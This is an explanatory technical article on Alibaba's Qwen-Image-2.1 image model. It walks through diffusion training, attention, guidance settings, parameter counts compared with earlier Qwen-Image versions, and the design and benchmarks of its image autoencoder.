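# Qwen-Image-2.1: a 7-billion-parameter model for generating and editing images

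## What Qwen-Image-2.1 is, and how such a model makes a picture

Qwen-Image-2.1 is an AI model that makes pictures from written descriptions and edits existing ones. The Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, released it in September 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download the model files. It came out no later than 20 September, when gen-ai.news published *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1 claims to beat closed models* (2026). The files are in Qwen's own repository and on Hugging Face and ModelScope, two sites where developers share models. The licence covers research, and commercial users need a separate one from Qwen.

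A user can type a description to get a new picture, or supply a picture with an instruction ("make the jacket green") to get an altered one. One request can include up to ten reference images, so a user could ask for a living room that combines a sofa from one photograph with a lamp from another. Yang (杨, 2026) writes in *Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro 和 Turbo API 上线千问 AI 平台* that a user can also edit just part of a picture by circling the area, painting over it, or supplying a mask, which is a separate image that marks the area.

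The model also produces and edits transparent images. An ordinary digital picture stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue. The RGBA format adds a fourth, alpha, which records how transparent the pixel is, so a designer can lay a logo or product shot over any background. TechNode reports "native 2K output" in several shapes. Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2.1*, a guide from a company that publishes compressed versions of AI models, lists presets from 2048×2048 for a square to 2752×1536 for widescreen, all with a little over 4 million pixels.

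Much of the press coverage focused on the model's small size. The part that produces the image has 7 billion parameters, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, reported the developers' claim that the model beats Google's Nano Banana 2.0 on their internal benchmarks. A faster version, Turbo, followed within three weeks, as gen-ai.news reported on 9 October in *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, an 8-Step 7B Image Model* (2026). Qwen's model page lists generation, editing and transparent images for Turbo too.

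Much of what Qwen has published about the internal design of these models concerns the predecessor, Qwen-Image-2.0. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) came out in May, four months before 2.1. The two models are known to share some features, such as an encoder family and a 40-step sampling process. For other features, the 2.0 design is only a reasonable guess about 2.1.

### Learning to remove noise

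Both are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random numbers and removes the randomness little by little until a picture is left. To learn this it needs examples of pictures at every stage of ruin, and developers can make those cheaply by mixing noise into finished pictures. The 2.0 report gives the recipe in its passage on distillation, the technique behind fast versions such as Turbo:

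x_t = (1 − t)·x + t·noise

Here x is the clean data, the noise is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, and t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). For a single number with a clean value of 0.8 and a random draw of −0.4, the mixture at t = 0.25 is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. At t = 0.75 it is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and at t = 1 only the −0.4 remains. A picture consists of many such numbers, each with its own random draw and all with the same t.

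In flow matching, the usual way to train a network with this formula, the network receives the mixture, the value of t and the prompt, and predicts the difference between the noise and the clean value. In the example, that difference is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. It is the rate at which the mixture changes as t rises, so subtracting t times the difference from the mixture gives the clean value. With a mixture of −0.1 at t = 0.75, the result is −0.1 − 0.75 × (−1.2) = 0.8. The training software made the mixture, so it can calculate the true difference. It measures the error in the prediction, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process with the next example.

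The 2.0 report gives the formula alongside a flow-matching objective for an auxiliary network in distillation. Unsloth's settings for 2.1 include a "flow shift", a control for flow-matching models. So both main networks very probably learn this target.

One step would be enough only if the prediction were perfect, which it can't be because many different pictures are compatible with the same noise. Suppose that at a certain spot, half of the training pictures have a light wall, with a value of 0.8, and the other half have a dark wall, with a value of −0.8. Pure noise doesn't show which is right, so the guess with the smallest average error is the midpoint, 0. Moving there in one step would produce a grey wall, which no training picture contains. The model instead moves a fortieth of the way, so a value that starts at −0.4 goes to −0.39. The dark wall is now very slightly more likely, so the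 next prediction is slightly darker, and after forty such steps the value is close to −0.8.

Each of these moves is a denoising step. The standard number for 2.1 is 40, according to gen-ai.news and Unsloth. The multi-step version of 2.0 in Qwen's comparison also takes 40 steps, while Turbo takes 8.

### One request, from prompt to pixels

Suppose a user types "a red kettle on a white table, with the word TEA on its side". The software first splits the sentence into tokens, the units a transformer works on, which for text are words or pieces of words. The condition encoder then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context, so "red" gets a different vector in "red kettle" than in "red wine".

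Both models use Qwen3-VL as the encoder, a vision-language model that can process pictures as well as text. For 2.1, Unsloth specifies the version with 8 billion parameters. The 2.0 report describes the encoder as frozen, meaning that the Qwen team did not change its parameters while training the rest of the system.

The picture begins as a grid of random numbers. This grid is a latent, a compressed form of an image that a separate network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), can later expand into pixels. In Qwen-Image-2.0, each side of the image shrinks 16-fold and each grid position holds 64 numbers. A 2048×2048 picture therefore corresponds to a 128×128 grid, with about 1 million numbers in place of 12.6 million colour values. The random numbers depend on a seed, a whole number that the user can fix to compare settings from the same starting point.

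The third network, the diffusion transformer, does the denoising. It works on a sequence of tokens that contains both the encoder's text vectors and small patches of the latent, and it passes the sequence through a stack of layers. What lets the word "red" affect the right part of the picture is attention, an operation inside each layer. For every token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares one token's query with the keys of all tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and replaces the token's content with the weighted sum of the values:

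output_i = Σ_j w_ij · v_j, where w_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d)

In the formula, q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and q·k / √d is the score. Suppose a patch in the middle of the kettle has a score of 2 with "red" and 0 with both "white" and "table". If those were the only three tokens, the weights would be about 0.79 for "red" and 0.11 for each of the others, so the patch would receive mostly the value for "red". Patches exchange information with one another in the same way. Without this exchange, nothing would join the spout to the body or keep the three letters of TEA on one line.

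Attention is also why the model works on latents. It compares every token with every other, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of comparisons, and a transformer that treated each of 4 million pixels as a token would be far too slow.

After its last layer, the transformer outputs one predicted difference for each number in the latent. A simple program called the sampler moves the latent a small step in the predicted direction and returns it to the transformer for the next round. The early rounds largely fix the layout, including where the kettle stands and where the light comes from. Fine texture and the edges of the letters appear later, when little noise is left to hide them.

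Many diffusion models add classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's effect. At each step the transformer makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the gap between them:

guided = without + g × (with − without)

With g = 4, predictions of −1.2 with the prompt and −1.0 without it combine to −1.8. The network has to learn both kinds of prediction. The 2.0 report lists an "unconditional dropout" setting of 0.1, so roughly one training example in ten came without its prompt.

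The recommended amount of guidance differs across the family. The sample code that Qwen (2025) published with the first Qwen-Image sets g to 4.0 over 50 steps and uses a blank text for the prediction without the prompt. For 2.1, Unsloth's recipe for Diffusers, a widely used software library, sets g to 1.0. At that value the formula returns only the prediction with the prompt, so guidance is off and the second prediction is unnecessary. The same guide's recipe for another program, stable-diffusion.cpp, uses 20 steps and sets g to 6.0. Two people comparing their pictures from Qwen-Image-2.1 may therefore have used rather different procedures.

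After the last step, the decoder half of the VAE expands the latent into pixels in one pass, producing the picture of a kettle.

### What changes when the user supplies a picture

Now suppose that the user uploads the finished kettle and asks for a blue one. The new picture again starts as noise, and the transformer again cleans it up over the same series of steps. What differs is the input. In 2.0, Qwen3-VL processes the uploaded picture together with the instruction, and the encoder half of the VAE compresses the picture into a latent of its own. The system keeps Qwen3-VL's vectors for the text, swaps its vectors for the picture with the VAE's latent, and joins the two into one sequence:

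h = Concat(E_x, h_y)

E_x stands for the latent of the source picture and h_y for the text vectors. Because the source is now part of the transformer's input, attention can carry the shape of the handle or the grain of the table from the source picture into the new one. The 2.0 design accepts several source pictures this way, and 2.1 accepts up to ten.

A diffusion model working this way generates the whole picture afresh, including the parts that needed no change, whereas an editing program such as Photoshop leaves alone every pixel that the user doesn't touch. The network therefore has to learn to copy those parts faithfully. In training 2.0, the Qwen team rewarded it for keeping unedited regions consistent with the source. Yang's notice on 2.1 lists better consistency among the model's selling points, with faces that stay recognisable and products that keep their lettering, texture and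 shape as far as possible.

Generation and editing thus use the same three networks: the condition encoder, the VAE and the diffusion transformer. The 2.0 report describes this division for 2.0, and the way the 2.1 files are packaged shows it for 2.1. Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF*, a compressed copy of the model for home computers, contains only the diffusion transformer, so users must also download the VAE and the Qwen3-VL encoder to produce a picture.

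## What the seven billion parameters are, and how earlier Qwen-Image models compare

The "7B" in descriptions of Qwen-Image-2.1 refers only to the diffusion transformer. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reprints the notes for version 0.41.0 of the Diffusers library, which added support for the model on 6 October. According to those notes, the "visual generation component" has 7 billion parameters. The Qwen3-VL encoder and the VAE add to that total. Naming the model after the transformer makes some sense, since the transformer runs 40 times for each picture and the encoder runs once. But a reader who sees "7 billion parameters" in a headline could easily mistake it for the size of the whole system, which is about twice as large.

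### The size of the whole system

The encoder is the largest part, with 8 billion parameters. *Chimera Learns to Draw* (2026), a Design & Reuse article by Jacques van Rhyn and Daniel Chvat of the chip designer Quadric, describes it as a 36-layer model in the 8-billion-parameter class.

The parameter counts in model names are rounded. The encoder in the first Qwen-Image is labeled "7B", but the layers in its published configuration have about 7.2 billion parameters, not counting the table that turns words into vectors. The actual size of 2.1's encoder could differ from 8 billion by more than half a billion.

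The VAE is tiny by comparison. In Qwen-Image-2.0, the half that compresses pictures has 79 million parameters and the half that rebuilds them has 259 million, according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*. If the VAE in 2.1 is of similar size, the sum for 2.1 is:

7 (transformer) + 8 (encoder) + 0.3 (VAE) ≈ 15.3 billion

Qwen-Image-2.0 has a fourth network, the prompt enhancer, which rewrites a short request as a long, detailed one before it reaches the encoder. The Qwen team built it from Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with about 9 billion parameters, so the full 2.0 service may use around 24 billion. The enhancer is a separate program, and 2.1 can work without one. Quadric's version of 2.1 turns a one-line prompt into an image using only the encoder, the transformer and the VAE's decoder. About 15 billion parameters is therefore the fairer figure for someone who runs 2.1 at home.

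The same sum for the first Qwen-Image gives 27 billion parameters. NVIDIA, which hosts that model for developers, lists 20 billion for the transformer, 7 billion for the encoder and 127 million for the VAE. From the first model to 2.1, the transformer shrank by about two thirds, but the whole system shrank by a little over 40%. The encoder grew slightly, and the VAE more than doubled in size if it resembles the one in 2.0.

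### Eight releases before Turbo

Qwen released the weights of the first Qwen-Image on 4 August 2025 and the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) the next day. The report already describes a model for both generation and editing, trained to generate images from text, edit images, and reconstruct input images. It includes results on three editing benchmarks.

vLLM's *Qwen/Qwen-Image*, a guide to running the family on vLLM's server software, lists the August model as text-to-image only. Qwen-Image-Edit, which edits a single picture, came out the same month as a separate download. Anyone who wanted to generate an image and then edit it had to store two transformers of 20 billion parameters each.

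Qwen then updated the editing model separately. In September, it kept the architecture for Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 but trained the model further on several input pictures joined together, so users could combine a person with a product or put someone into a new scene. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 keeps faces and objects more consistent and comes with built-in LoRAs, small sets of extra weights that adapt a model to a particular style or task. The "2511" stands for November 2025, the month given in vLLM's guide, but Qwen dates the release to 23 December.

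In December, Qwen released Qwen-Image-2512, an update to the text-to-image model to make its pictures more realistic, and Qwen-Image-Layered, which splits a finished picture into a stack of transparent RGBA layers. The published configurations of the editing and layered models have the same 60 network layers and 24 attention heads as the August original, so for the first five months Qwen was retraining one design for different jobs.

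Qwen-Image-2.0 combined generation and editing in one model. Qwen announced it on 10 February 2026 and at first offered it only as an online service. The Decoder, an AI news site, pointed out that with a combined model, any improvement in generation also benefits editing. The size of 2.0 is less certain than that of 2.1. The entry *Qwen-Image-2.0* on the developer site lablab.ai lists 7 billion parameters for the part that produces the image and 8 billion for the encoder.

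Version 2.1 followed in September, with downloadable weights but a stricter licence. Qwen had released the first generation's base, editing and layered models under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Qwen-Image Family*. The French site Developpez.com reported the change of licence in the headline of *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images* (2026).

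杨 reports that in October Qwen added Turbo, which has the same 7-billion-parameter architecture as 2.1. 杨 also covers a Pro version, available through Qwen's paid API, but doesn't give its size.

| Model | Release | Task | Transformer | Encoder | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | Generates | 20B | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | August 2025 | Edits one picture | 20B | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | Apache 2.0 |
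| Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | September 2025 | Edits, with several input pictures | 20B | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-Layered | December 2025 | Splits a picture into RGBA layers | 20B | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | December 2025 | Edits, with several input pictures | 20B | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | December 2025 | Generates | 20B | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | Apache 2.0 |
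| Qwen-Image-2.0 | February 2026 | Generates and edits | 7B (lablab.ai) | Qwen3-VL, 8B | Online service at launch |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | September 2026 | Generates and edits, including RGBA | 7B | Qwen3-VL, 8B | Qwen research licence |
| Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo | October 2026 | As 2.1, in 8 steps | 7B | Qwen3-VL, 8B | Qwen research licence |

### How the first Qwen-Image works

The first Qwen-Image has the same three parts as its successors. Its condition encoder is Qwen2.5-VL, which the team kept frozen. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* gives three reasons for choosing a vision-language model over a pure language model. The vision-language model's representations of words and pictures already match, it is still good at language, and it accepts pictures as input, which editing requires.

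The software adds a fixed instruction before the user's prompt to describe the image's colours, quantities, text, shapes and spatial relationships. It then takes the output of the encoder's last layer, a vector of 3,584 numbers for each token. It uses a different fixed instruction when the request includes a picture.

The team started with the VAE from Wan 2.1, an Alibaba video model. They froze the encoder, which compresses images, and retrained only the decoder, which rebuilds them, using documents, slides and posters to preserve small text. The VAE shrinks each side of an image 8-fold and stores 16 numbers at each grid position.

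The transformer then groups these positions into 2×2 blocks, so each image token holds 64 numbers and covers 16×16 pixels. A 1024×1024-pixel image becomes 4,096 tokens.

The first Qwen-Image differs most visibly from 2.0 in editing. It gives the transformer both the vision-language model's vectors, which represent the meaning of the source picture, and the VAE's latent, which represents its fine detail. Qwen-Image-2.0 gives the transformer only the latent of the source picture.

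The transformer is a dual-stream MMDiT with 60 layers. Text and image tokens share the attention operation but have separate weights for everything else. One set of matrices computes queries, keys and values for image patches, and another set of the same size computes them for words. The idea comes from Stable Diffusion 3, and the FLUX and Seedream models also use it. Separate weights are reasonable because words and patches are very different kinds of data, but they add many parameters, as the count below shows.

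Attention alone does not account for a token's position, so the model rotates each query and key by angles that depend on that position. The score between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are. An image patch has a row and a column, both counted from the centre of the picture. Of the 128 numbers in each query or key, 56 encode the row, 56 the column, and 16 a frame number, which allows for several pictures or video.

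Text has no rows or columns, so the team had to assign it positions on the image grid. ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 puts text in a single row, which makes text tokens hard to distinguish from patches in the image's middle row. The Qwen team instead places text along the grid's diagonal, so each token's row and column numbers are the same. The team named this method MSRoPE and kept it for 2.0. The angles follow a fixed formula, so the method adds no parameters.

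### Counting to 20 billion

The first model's size follows from the dimensions of its transformer. According to its technical report, the transformer has 60 layers, each with 24 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation. Each head works with vectors of 128 numbers, so the transformer's width is 24 × 128 = 3,072. Hugging Face's *QwenImageTransformer2DModel*, the documentation for the published code, lists the same number of layers, number of heads and head size.

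A matrix that turns one vector of 3,072 numbers into another has 3,072², or about 9.4 million, parameters. That is a convenient unit for the rest of the count. Within one layer, the weights for image tokens consist of three parts:

- Attention needs four such matrices, one each for queries, keys and values and one that mixes the results of the heads. That makes 4 units.
- After attention, every token passes through a feed-forward network, which widens its vector to 12,288 numbers and narrows it again. Since 12,288 is 4 × 3,072, each of the two matrices counts as 4 units, for a total of 8.
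- The modulation takes 6 units. It adjusts the layer to the amount of noise left in the picture.

Modulation accounts for a surprisingly large share of the total. The transformer's work shifts from layout to fine texture as t falls, so every layer needs t as an input. A small network turns t into a vector of 3,072 numbers, and in each layer a large matrix turns that vector into six others of the same length. Two of them multiply the signal, one before attention and one before the feed-forward network. Two more are added to the signal at the same places, and the last two control how much of each operation's result goes back into the token. Because the matrix produces six vectors from one of the same length, it requires 6 units.

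The total for image tokens is 4 + 8 + 6 = 18 units. A dual-stream layer has the same again for text tokens, which makes 36:

36 × 3,072² ≈ 340 million parameters per layer

60 × 340 million ≈ 20.4 billion parameters

The parts outside the transformer's layers add little to the parameter count. For example, the matrix that converts the encoder's vectors of 3,584 numbers to the transformer's width has 11 million parameters.

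The report's configuration table doesn't list modulation, so the 6 units for it come from the standard MMDiT design. The published total of 20 billion parameters is good evidence for including them, because the layers would hold only 13.6 billion without modulation.

By this count, the 20.4 billion parameters fall into three equal groups of 6.8 billion: the attention and feed-forward weights for image tokens, a duplicate set for text tokens, and the modulation parameters, which only pass on a single number, t.

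### How 2.1 gets by with a third of that

The parameter count for 2.1 is an estimate based on the layer sizes in the Quadric article, not on the model's own configuration file. Design & Reuse gives 32 layers with a width of 4,096. Those figures deserve some trust because Quadric had to rebuild the network piece by piece for its own processor design, and tested its rebuilt transformer layer on the official model's inputs. The outputs were almost identical to the official model's, with a cosine similarity of 0.99999999 (1 would be a perfect match in direction), which would have been impossible with the wrong width.

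If 7 billion parameters are split evenly across 32 layers, each layer has about 219 million. The unit is now larger, at 4,096² (16.8 million) parameters, so a layer contains about 13 units, compared with 36 in the old one.

This almost rules out the old dual-stream layout. Two sets of attention matrices and two feed-forward networks of the usual proportions would take 24 units, or 12.9 billion parameters, before counting any modulation parameters. Text and image tokens in 2.1 must therefore share most of their weights. This agrees with The Decoder's description of the model's predecessor as processing both kinds of token in a single stream.

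How the 13 units divide is harder to say. Attention in its standard form takes 4, which leaves 9 for the feed-forward network and the modulation together. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a type of feed-forward network called SwiGLU, which has three matrices instead of two. If 2.1 uses it too, with an inner width of 12,288 as in the first model, the three matrices take exactly 9 units:

32 × (4 + 9) × 4,096² ≈ 6.98 billion parameters

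The fit is close, and the sizes of Unsloth's compressed copies also suggest about seven billion parameters. These copies store most parameters in one byte each, and the files are 7.12 and 7.26 gigabytes.

But the sum leaves no room for a modulation matrix in every layer, although the Quadric article clearly states that t modulates every layer. The model might use a single matrix to compute the modulation once for all layers, which would add at most 0.1 billion parameters. Alternatively, each layer might still have its own, smaller matrix. The 2.0 report describes a form of modulation that multiplies the signal but no longer adds anything to it, so four vectors might be enough instead of six. If 2.1 had four per layer, they would take up 4 units, and the feed-forward network would have an inner width of only about 6,800. That would be unusually narrow for a transformer of this width, so the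 shared matrix seems more likely.

If the Qwen team had started from the 2025 transformer, sharing weights between text and images would have halved every layer, cutting the total from 20.4 to 10.2 billion parameters. Removing the remaining modulation matrices would have cut another 3.4 billion, leaving 6.8 billion.

Going from 60 layers of width 3,072 to 32 layers of width 4,096 reduces the parameter count by less than 0.4 billion, because the wider layers are much bigger. The larger feed-forward network then adds about 0.5 billion, bringing the total to 7.0 billion.

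By this estimate, shared weights account for about three quarters of the reduction, however the 13 units are divided. The remaining quarter comes from fewer modulation parameters if the shared-matrix reading is right, and otherwise partly from a narrower feed-forward network.

The smaller parameter count mostly saves storage. In the first model, image tokens never passed through the text weights, and the modulation matrices processed one vector per denoising step, however many tokens the image had. The weights applied to each image token totaled 6.8 billion, compared with about 7 billion in 2.1, so the two models' matrices do roughly the same amount of arithmetic per image token. Only attention, which compares tokens with one another, now takes less computation. The computation per pair of tokens grows with the number of layers times their width, and that product has fallen by 29%.

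## How images and their transparency are compressed and rebuilt

The VAE determines how many tokens the transformer has to compare, because it sets how fine a grid of numbers represents the picture. The Qwen team has documented the VAE inside Qwen-Image-2.0 and a closely related suite of four VAEs, which Zhang, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) present in *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report*. They write that Qwen-Image-2.0 uses an intermediate variant developed with the same methods. The sizes are consistent with this. The closest model in the suite has 76 million parameters in its encoder and 248 million in its decoder, slightly fewer than the 79 million and 259 million in Qwen-Image-2.0's VAE.

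It is less certain which VAE 2.1 uses. The most likely candidate is a later VAE from the same family, since 2.1 came out only four months after the 2.0 report and makes pictures at the same 2K resolution. It is probably not an exact copy, because the documented VAEs take in three colour values per pixel and 2.1 also has to handle transparency. The compression details below are therefore documented for the suite or for 2.0, and are only a good guess for 2.1.

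### The same million numbers on a coarser grid

A setting such as f8c16 fixes how far each side of the picture shrinks (f) and how many numbers each grid position holds (C). For a picture of H by W pixels, the latent holds this many numbers in total:

N = C · H · W / f²

The first Qwen-Image uses f8c16, so a 2048×2048 picture becomes a 256×256 grid of 65,536 positions with 16 numbers each, or 1,048,576 numbers in total. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses f16c64, so the same picture becomes a 128×128 grid of 16,384 positions with 64 numbers each, which gives the same total. Both latents hold one number for every twelve colour values in the picture. The new VAE therefore stores as many numbers as the old one in a quarter of the positions, although it is often described as "high-compression".

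The argument for the coarser grid is that it reduces the transformer's computation. Zhang and colleagues give the number of tokens as H·W / f², so doubling f would cut the tokens to a quarter and attention's comparisons to a sixteenth.

That calculation assumes one token per grid position, but the transformer in the first Qwen-Image groups positions into 2×2 blocks. For a 2048×2048 image, it receives 65,536 / 4 = 16,384 tokens of 64 numbers each. An f16c64 latent with one token per position gives tokens of the same number and size, so by this comparison it saves nothing.

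The team's own small-scale experiments use the same arrangement, pairing f8 latents with 2×2 grouping and f16 latents with no grouping, so a 256×256 image takes 256 tokens either way.

The coarser grid would save computation only if the transformer also grouped positions together. With 2×2 blocks, a 2048×2048 picture would take 4,096 tokens of 256 numbers each, a quarter as many as with one token per position. There is weak evidence that 2.1 does this. Unsloth tells users to choose dimensions divisible by 32, and all of Qwen's native presets are. An f16 VAE with one token per position would need only multiples of 16, while 2×2 grouping, or a VAE that shrinks each side 32-fold, would need multiples of 32. But the rule could equally be a cautious convention.

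Storing more numbers at each position adds very little computation to the transformer, because its first layer converts every token to the same width regardless of its original length. But a position with 64 loosely organised numbers is harder for a diffusion model to learn than one with 16, and much of the VAE's design is meant to address this.

### Inside the encoder and the decoder

The encoder is a stack of convolutions, small filters that slide over the picture and compute each output from a window of neighbouring values. Steps between the convolutions gradually shrink the grid of values by merging neighbours, which can lose fine detail such as the gap between two strokes of a letter.

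The suite addresses this problem with a global skip connection, a second route from the pixels to the latent that bypasses the early shrinking steps. It moves information from space into channels, the separate numbers stored at each grid position. For a block of 16×16 pixels with three colour values each, a space-to-channel operation puts all 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values at one grid position, in a fixed order and without averaging. A reshaping step then fits them to the depth of the latent. The convolutions no longer have to carry every edge through the whole stack, so they can use their capacity for what the direct route misses.

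To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained an f16c64 model from scratch in three versions: without skip connections, with local ones that each span a single stage, and with the global one. The global version learned fastest, so they used it in all four models. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* mentions shortcut connections without trained parameters, which could be either local or global.

Many image VAEs also contain attention layers, but the suite has none. Even on the final 128×128 grid of a 2048×2048 picture, attention would have to compare 268 million pairs of positions, while a 3×3 convolution needs about 147,000 look-ups. The gap would be far wider on the larger grids of the earlier stages, and the memory that attention needs in training grows just as steeply. The team saw no significant loss of quality after removing the attention layers, which is plausible because rebuilding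 texture in one part of a picture rarely depends on distant parts.

The VAE's decoder is more than three times the size of its encoder because of how often each one runs. Training the diffusion transformer requires the encoder to compress millions of pictures, so a slow encoder would hold up the most expensive part of the project. The decoder isn't needed during that training, and producing a picture for a user takes only one pass through it, so a slow decoder adds little delay.

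The encoder in Qwen-Image-2.0 is "light" compared with those in other VAEs that shrink each side of an image 16-fold. Tencent's HunyuanImage-3.0, for example, uses a VAE with 389 million parameters in the encoder and 871 million in the decoder. The 2.0 encoder is still nearly 50% larger than the 54-million-parameter one in the first Qwen-Image.

### What the training rewards

A VAE learns by compressing pictures, rebuilding them and correcting its errors. The training loss, the number that this process tries to make small, has three parts:

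L_total = L_recon + λ₁ · L_lpips + λ₂ · L_align

The two λ values set how much the second and third parts count. The first part, L_recon, is an L1 loss, which measures the absolute difference between each original colour value and its rebuilt version. If a pixel's red value was 200 and is rebuilt as 190, that value contributes 10.

An L1 loss alone tends to favour blur. When the exact position of a hair is uncertain, a soft smear has a smaller expected error than a sharp hair in the wrong place. The perceptual loss, L_lpips, counteracts this by passing the original and rebuilt images through a network already trained on images and comparing its internal responses, which are quite different for a smear and a hair.

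The third part is meant to make the latent easier for the diffusion transformer to learn, a property the team calls "diffusability". A VAE trained only to rebuild pictures could give two similar kettles entirely different numbers. The decoder could still rebuild both, but the diffusion transformer would have a harder code to learn. The team therefore pushes the latent towards the features of DINOv2, a vision network from Meta whose internal vectors reflect what is in each part of a picture.

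The method needs the two to have the same length, so a trainable matrix first converts the latent vector at each position p into a vector z′_p as long as the DINOv2 vector f_p. Two penalties then apply:

direction: max(0, 1 − cos(z′_p, f_p) − m₁)

layout: max(0, |cos(z′_p, z′_q) − cos(f_p, f_q)| − m₂)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training averages the first penalty over all positions and the second over all pairs of positions p and q. The margins m₁ and m₂ set how much mismatch is allowed before a penalty applies. If both margins were 0.2, for example, a latent vector whose cosine with its DINOv2 counterpart is 0.9 would receive no penalty, and one with a cosine of 0.5 would receive a penalty of 0.3. For the second penalty, suppose two patches of the same kettle have a cosine of 0.8 in DINOv2 but only 0.3 in the latent. The penalty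 is then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which pushes the VAE to store the two patches more alike.

Zhang and colleagues compared several vision networks as the target, including DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3, and found that DINOv2 worked best. They also found that a middle layer of the network works better than the last one, because its features vary more smoothly across the picture and are easier for a latent to match. Mixing several layers only added noise.

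The team keeps the margins tight early in training and loosens them later, because matching DINOv2's features and preserving fine detail compete for the same 64 numbers. DINOv2's features represent the fact that an image shows a printed page well but the exact shape of each letter poorly, so a latent that copied them perfectly would have little room left for the letters. The team found that strong alignment improves diffusability most at the start of training. Once the latent is well organised overall, wider margins let the VAE add detail without disrupting that organisation. The 2.0 report describes the same schedule for its variant.

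The training omits two customary loss terms. One is the KL loss (for Kullback-Leibler divergence), which penalises latents whose values stray from a standard bell curve. This keeps the values in a limited range but restricts how much information they can store. DINOv2's features don't follow a bell curve, so with this loss the VAE would have to satisfy two contradictory targets. In the team's experience, this weakened the alignment and slowed the transformer's later training. The KL term was part of the original definition of a variational autoencoder, so the name is partly historical for this suite.

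Developers add an adversarial loss to sharpen detail. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish rebuilt pictures from originals, and trains the VAE to produce pictures that the discriminator mistakes for originals. Training the two networks against each other can become unstable, and the team concluded that the L1 and perceptual losses produce sharp pictures on their own, given enough data and training time. Neither the VAE in 2.1 nor the variant in 2.0 uses an adversarial loss.

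The team trained the suite on billions of pictures. They filtered out blurred ones, since a VAE that learns from blurred pictures will reproduce the blur. For text, they collected academic papers, slides, posters and web pages, and also rendered English and Chinese text with characters between 5 and 20 pixels in size. Models trained only on black text over white did poorly on real pictures, so the team placed the artificial text on photographs as well. The order of the data mattered, so training started with general pictures, then added real documents and finally the artificial text, while the resolution rose to 2K.

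### How much of the picture survives

The usual score for a rebuilt picture is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels. With colour values from 0 to 255, it is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

Higher scores are better, and each extra 3 decibels halves the squared error. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the VAEs of the first Qwen-Image and Qwen-Image-2.0 both score 33.42 dB at 256×256 pixels, according to the 2.0 report. That means a typical error of about 5 on the 255-point scale, which few people would notice.

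On the team's in-house collection of text-heavy pictures, the VAE in 2.0 scores 32.81 dB and the old one scores 36.63, so its squared error is 2.4 times as large as the old one's. This looks like a step backwards for a model family promoted for its text rendering, but the 2.0 VAE is still well ahead of the others compared that shrink each side 16-fold. The next best, from the video model Step-Video, reaches 29.62 dB.

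Zhang and colleagues got different results in later tests. Their f16c64 model scores 32.72 dB on ImageNet, slightly below the old VAE. On FFHQ, a collection of portraits that they tested at about 1,000 pixels a side, it scores 39.14 dB against the old VAE's 38.75. On a new set of text-rich pictures, it beats the old VAE by 1.06 dB.

This new set, OmniDoc-TokenBench, contains about 3,000 crops from English and Chinese documents, including books, slides, exam papers and newspapers. The team built it because PSNR is a poor measure of legibility. If "orange" is reconstructed as "orango", the word is wrong even though the image has hardly changed.

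To make the crops comparable, the team scaled each one to 256×256 pixels so that a Chinese character takes up about 16×16 pixels and an English letter about 10×10. An f16c64 latent therefore has roughly one grid position, or 64 numbers, for each Chinese character. Optical character recognition (OCR) software then counted the characters in each crop, and the team kept only crops with 200 to 600 Chinese characters or 300 to 600 English characters. The team removed near-duplicates by comparing short runs of characters, and people removed crops that were blurred or mostly blank.

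The main score compares two readings by the same OCR program, one of the original and one of the rebuilt picture:

score = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

The team calls this score normalized edit distance (NED), though here a higher value means a better match. "Orange" and "orango" differ by one edit in six letters, so the score is 0.83. It makes sense to use the OCR output from the original image as the reference, because OCR sometimes mistakes "rn" for "m" even on a clean page. If the reference were the true text, such mistakes would lower the VAE's score.

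The last column of the table belongs to an experiment on diffusion training, in which a lower score is better.

| VAE | Setting | ImageNet PSNR | OmniDoc PSNR | OmniDoc NED | Generation score (gFID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Qwen-Image | f8c16 | 33.42 | 24.94 | 0.907 | 17.68 |
| FLUX.1-dev | f8c16 | 32.84 | 26.24 | 0.955 | 25.41 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 | f16c64 | 32.72 | 26.00 | 0.924 | 9.52 |
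| Step-Video | f16c64 | 31.54 | 23.69 | 0.884 | 33.53 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 | f16c128 | 35.90 | 30.45 | 0.962 | 10.29 |
| FLUX.2-dev | f16c128 | 34.34 | 27.72 | 0.954 | 10.61 |
| VA-VAE | f16c32 | 27.75 | 17.50 | 0.349 | 6.03 |
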